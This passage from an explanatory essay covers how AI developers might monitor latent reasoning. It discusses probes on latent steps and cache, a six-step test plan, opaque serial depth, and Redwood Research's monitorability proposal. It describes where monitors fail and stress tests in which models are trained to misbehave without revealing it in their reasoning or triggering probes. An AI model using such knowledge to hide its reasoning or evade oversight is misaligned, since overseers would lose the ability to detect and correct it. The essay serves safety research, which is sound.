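If an entry takes the values 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, its running maximum is 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, so the probe can still detect a brief signal after it has passed. An earlier conference abstract by Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported that averaging did little better than chance, but in the newer version averaging and the running maximum perform similarly. Combining tokens at all seems to matter more than the method a monitor uses to do it.

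The same method could help with latent steps. If Carmen's 30 were readable only at steps 2 and 6, a running maximum would catch it at step 2 and keep it. But the maximum wouldn't show whether the model still held the 30 at step 4. The method also applies the same decoder everywhere, so it would miss a number that the model never stores in a format this decoder can read.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues also trained a second classifier on the shape of the trajectory, including its trend, its peaks and how long it stayed high. This helped most when the original probe failed on a new dataset. For one Gemma model, the original probe had an AUC of 0.307, so it usually ranked harmful answers below harmless ones. Flipping its output would have given 0.693. The trajectory classifier reached 0.802 without labels from the new dataset and 0.933 with them.

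Labels were fairly easy to get in this study. Probes trained on existing labelled examples placed in a fixed template did nearly as well as probes trained on each model's own reasoning (0.959 and 0.972 for one Qwen model). But large labelled collections of harmful text already exist, and nothing comparable exists for some other targets, such as plans to evade oversight.

The hardest cases were the 3% to 12% of samples in which the written reasoning and the answer disagreed about harmfulness. A monitor would most need information beyond the text in these cases, but with the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the probes caught only about 40% of them. Following the trajectory gave no significant improvement. All of these models reasoned in text, so it is unclear how far these results apply to latent steps.

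### A test plan for six latent steps

A developer could combine the methods from both fields to test a model like CODI. Suppose the developer wants to know whether a monitor could follow the first product in Carmen's problem. The test would use many similar problems in which that product is either 20 or 30.

To avoid the worst mistakes, the developer should prepare problems in which several pairs of numbers give each product, such as 10 × 3, 15 × 2 and 5 × 6 for 30, and test the probe on pairs left out of its training. Otherwise the probe could succeed by recognising the operands. The developer should also check that replacing the latent vectors with averages lowers the model's accuracy, and that the same type of probe can find something known to be in the vectors, such as a number printed in the question.

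1. **A probe for each step.** Train six probes, one per latent step, and test each on 400 new problems at its own step. Guessing gives 50%, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Liang and Pan have done this on small CODI models, and Sesodia and colleagues on looped ones.
2. **The six-by-six matrix.** Test every probe at every step. About two of the 36 scores would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck, so a stricter cutoff of about 57.5% is safer. Then repeat the test after subtracting each step's average vector, which removes any shift common to all problems. Researchers have moved lenses between steps, but apparently nobody has published the full matrix for an intermediate result.
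3. **A probe on the cache.** Train probes on the keys and values that each latent step leaves at each layer. Leave out the question's own entries, because a flexible probe could multiply 10 by 3 itself. This also appears to be untried on latent reasoning models, although Liang and Pan did restrict which cached steps the answer could use.
4. **A neutral perturbation.** Insert the same meaningless vector between two latent steps on every problem and train a probe on the model's response, much as neuroscientists flash a neutral picture during a delay. The response can't contain information that the model lacked, but attention might bring the 30 out of the cache into a form that a linear probe can read. Blocking attention to the question during the response would stop the model from simply working out the product again. This, too, seems to be untried.
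5. **A causal intervention.** Swap in one latent vector from a problem whose first product is 20 and check for an answer of 60. Do the same with the cached entries, then with both together. As a control, swap in vectors from a different problem with the same product, which should change nothing. Experiments on CODI and Coconut have covered much of this, though mostly with vectors and not with cached entries alone.

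| Result | Most likely meaning | What a monitor would need |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 scores are high | The code is stable | One probe |
| Only the diagonal is high, even after subtracting averages | The code changes at each step | A probe for each step |
| The scores form a checkerboard | The model alternates between two formats | Two probes |
| Probes fail at steps 3 to 5, but the cache probe works and swapping cached entries changes the answer | The model keeps the 30 in the cache | Readings from earlier steps as well as the current one |
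| Ordinary probes fail, but the response to the perturbation reveals the 30 | The 30 is stored in a form these probes can't read | A stronger decoder, or regular perturbations |
| All probes fail, but swaps change the answer to 60 | The model uses the 30 in an unknown format | A new decoder, and no trust in a negative result until then |
| Probes succeed, but no single swap changes the answer | The number is a spare copy or a by-product | Swaps of several copies at once |
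| Probes and swaps all fail, although the controls work | The model probably never computed the 30 | A look for the shortcut it took |

A successful test would show the developer how to read one variable that people already knew about, but not what else the six vectors contain.

### Measuring how much reasoning can go unwritten

A company can limit how much hidden reasoning an architecture allows, instead of asking whether a monitor can read it. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a way to measure that amount. They break the model's computation into simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and define depth as the length of the longest chain of operations between points that people can read. Operations that run in parallel don't add to the depth. Summing eight numbers takes seven additions but has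 a depth of three, because the model can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair.

In an ordinary transformer, the chain ends at each written token, because the token can be read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind calculated an opaque serial depth of at most 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only eight operations to the smallest model's depth.

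Latent steps matter much more, because the chain continues from one step to the next. Sheffield and colleagues, at the safety organisation Redwood Research, use a slightly different set of operations and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the size of the residual stream, S is the length of the text, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. GPT-2 has 12 layers and 768 dimensions, so with 1,024 tokens its depth is about 12 × (40 + 10 + 17) = 804. Six latent steps raise this to 4,824, about the depth of an ordinary 72-layer model of the same width.

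That calculation assumes that nobody can read the latent vectors. If a monitor could read all of them fully, the depth would drop back to 804. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the vectors can be read, and mention the logit lens as one way they might be. Sheffield and colleagues avoid the question by counting a point in the computation as readable only if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable material there, developers haven't since added other kinds of output, and the model still treats that output as the same kind of data. Coconut's vectors don't meet this definition, even if a probe can read them well.

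A company can apply the rule before training a model, but the rule doesn't account for what training does to readability. Under the rule, a chain of thought still counts as readable after ordinary reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish, and better probes never improve a model's score. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) also describes monitoring failures on tasks for which the model needed to write out its reasoning, so low depth does not guarantee that monitoring will work.

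The measure is still useful for comparing designs. Sheffield and colleagues put every open model with written reasoning at 17,000 or less, while some proposed designs could far exceed that by carrying unreadable information through an entire text. Looping adds less. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that a looped model doesn't build up hidden state over a whole response, and that extra loops presumably stop helping at some point. Based on Pachocki's figure, Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. Even doubling the depth would equal years of growth in ordinary transformers.

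In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to report opaque serial depth for all general-purpose models, including internal prototypes, that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. A company could report the depth as a multiple of an open model's depth, calculated by the same method. Sheffield and colleagues also recommend this, because estimates vary with how much the evaluator simplifies the computation. Outside evaluators could check the figure without seeing the design by interviewing staff, as long as employees had a way to report false claims. Redwood also wants companies to publish how they would trade performance against monitorability, and to let outsiders review stress tests in which researchers train a model to misbehave without revealing the misbehavior in its reasoning.

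### Avoid latent reasoning, or rely on internal access?

The case for avoiding latent reasoning is mainly that a text monitor can catch a suspicious plan that nobody anticipated, while a probe detects only what someone trained it to detect. Outsiders can also check written reasoning, if the developer shares it. And if one company gains an advantage by giving up written reasoning, others may follow. Hashim reports that some researchers therefore see any step toward latent reasoning as crossing a line, even if Astra itself has changed little. TNW (2026) notes that people on both sides of the Astra dispute co-wrote the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues. Pachocki says he wants to prevent "a race into unmonitorability", which he blames on confused reporting.

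People who favor relying on internal access can reply that written reasoning is already becoming less dependable. Pachocki himself, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, describes OpenAI's ability to rely on it as "progressively diminishing". Probes can also outperform text monitors on models that write out their reasoning. In Chrabąszcz and colleagues' main test, language models that read the reasoning predicted harmful answers with AUCs of 0.66 to 0.88, below the average for pooled probes. In Ferreira and colleagues' study, the probe scored 0.81 on common-sense questions, compared with 0.68 for the text monitor. A developer who avoided latent reasoning but never looked inside the model would miss some of what these probes found.

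These results show that probes are a good addition to written reasoning, but they don't show that probes can replace it. The strongest results come from models that still write their reasoning, or from probes that read the answer rather than the latent steps. They also concern behaviours for which researchers had labels. For detecting unanticipated plans in latent vectors, the closest substitutes for written reasoning are tools such as the natural language autoencoder, whose output contains too many false claims to rely on alone. For now, a monitor would lose more by giving up readable text than it could gain from access to the model's internals.

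That could change, and companies could test for it by extending Redwood's stress tests to probes. They could train a latent reasoning model to misbehave without triggering a probe on its latent steps, then have people who don't know what the misbehaviour is build new probes to try to catch it.
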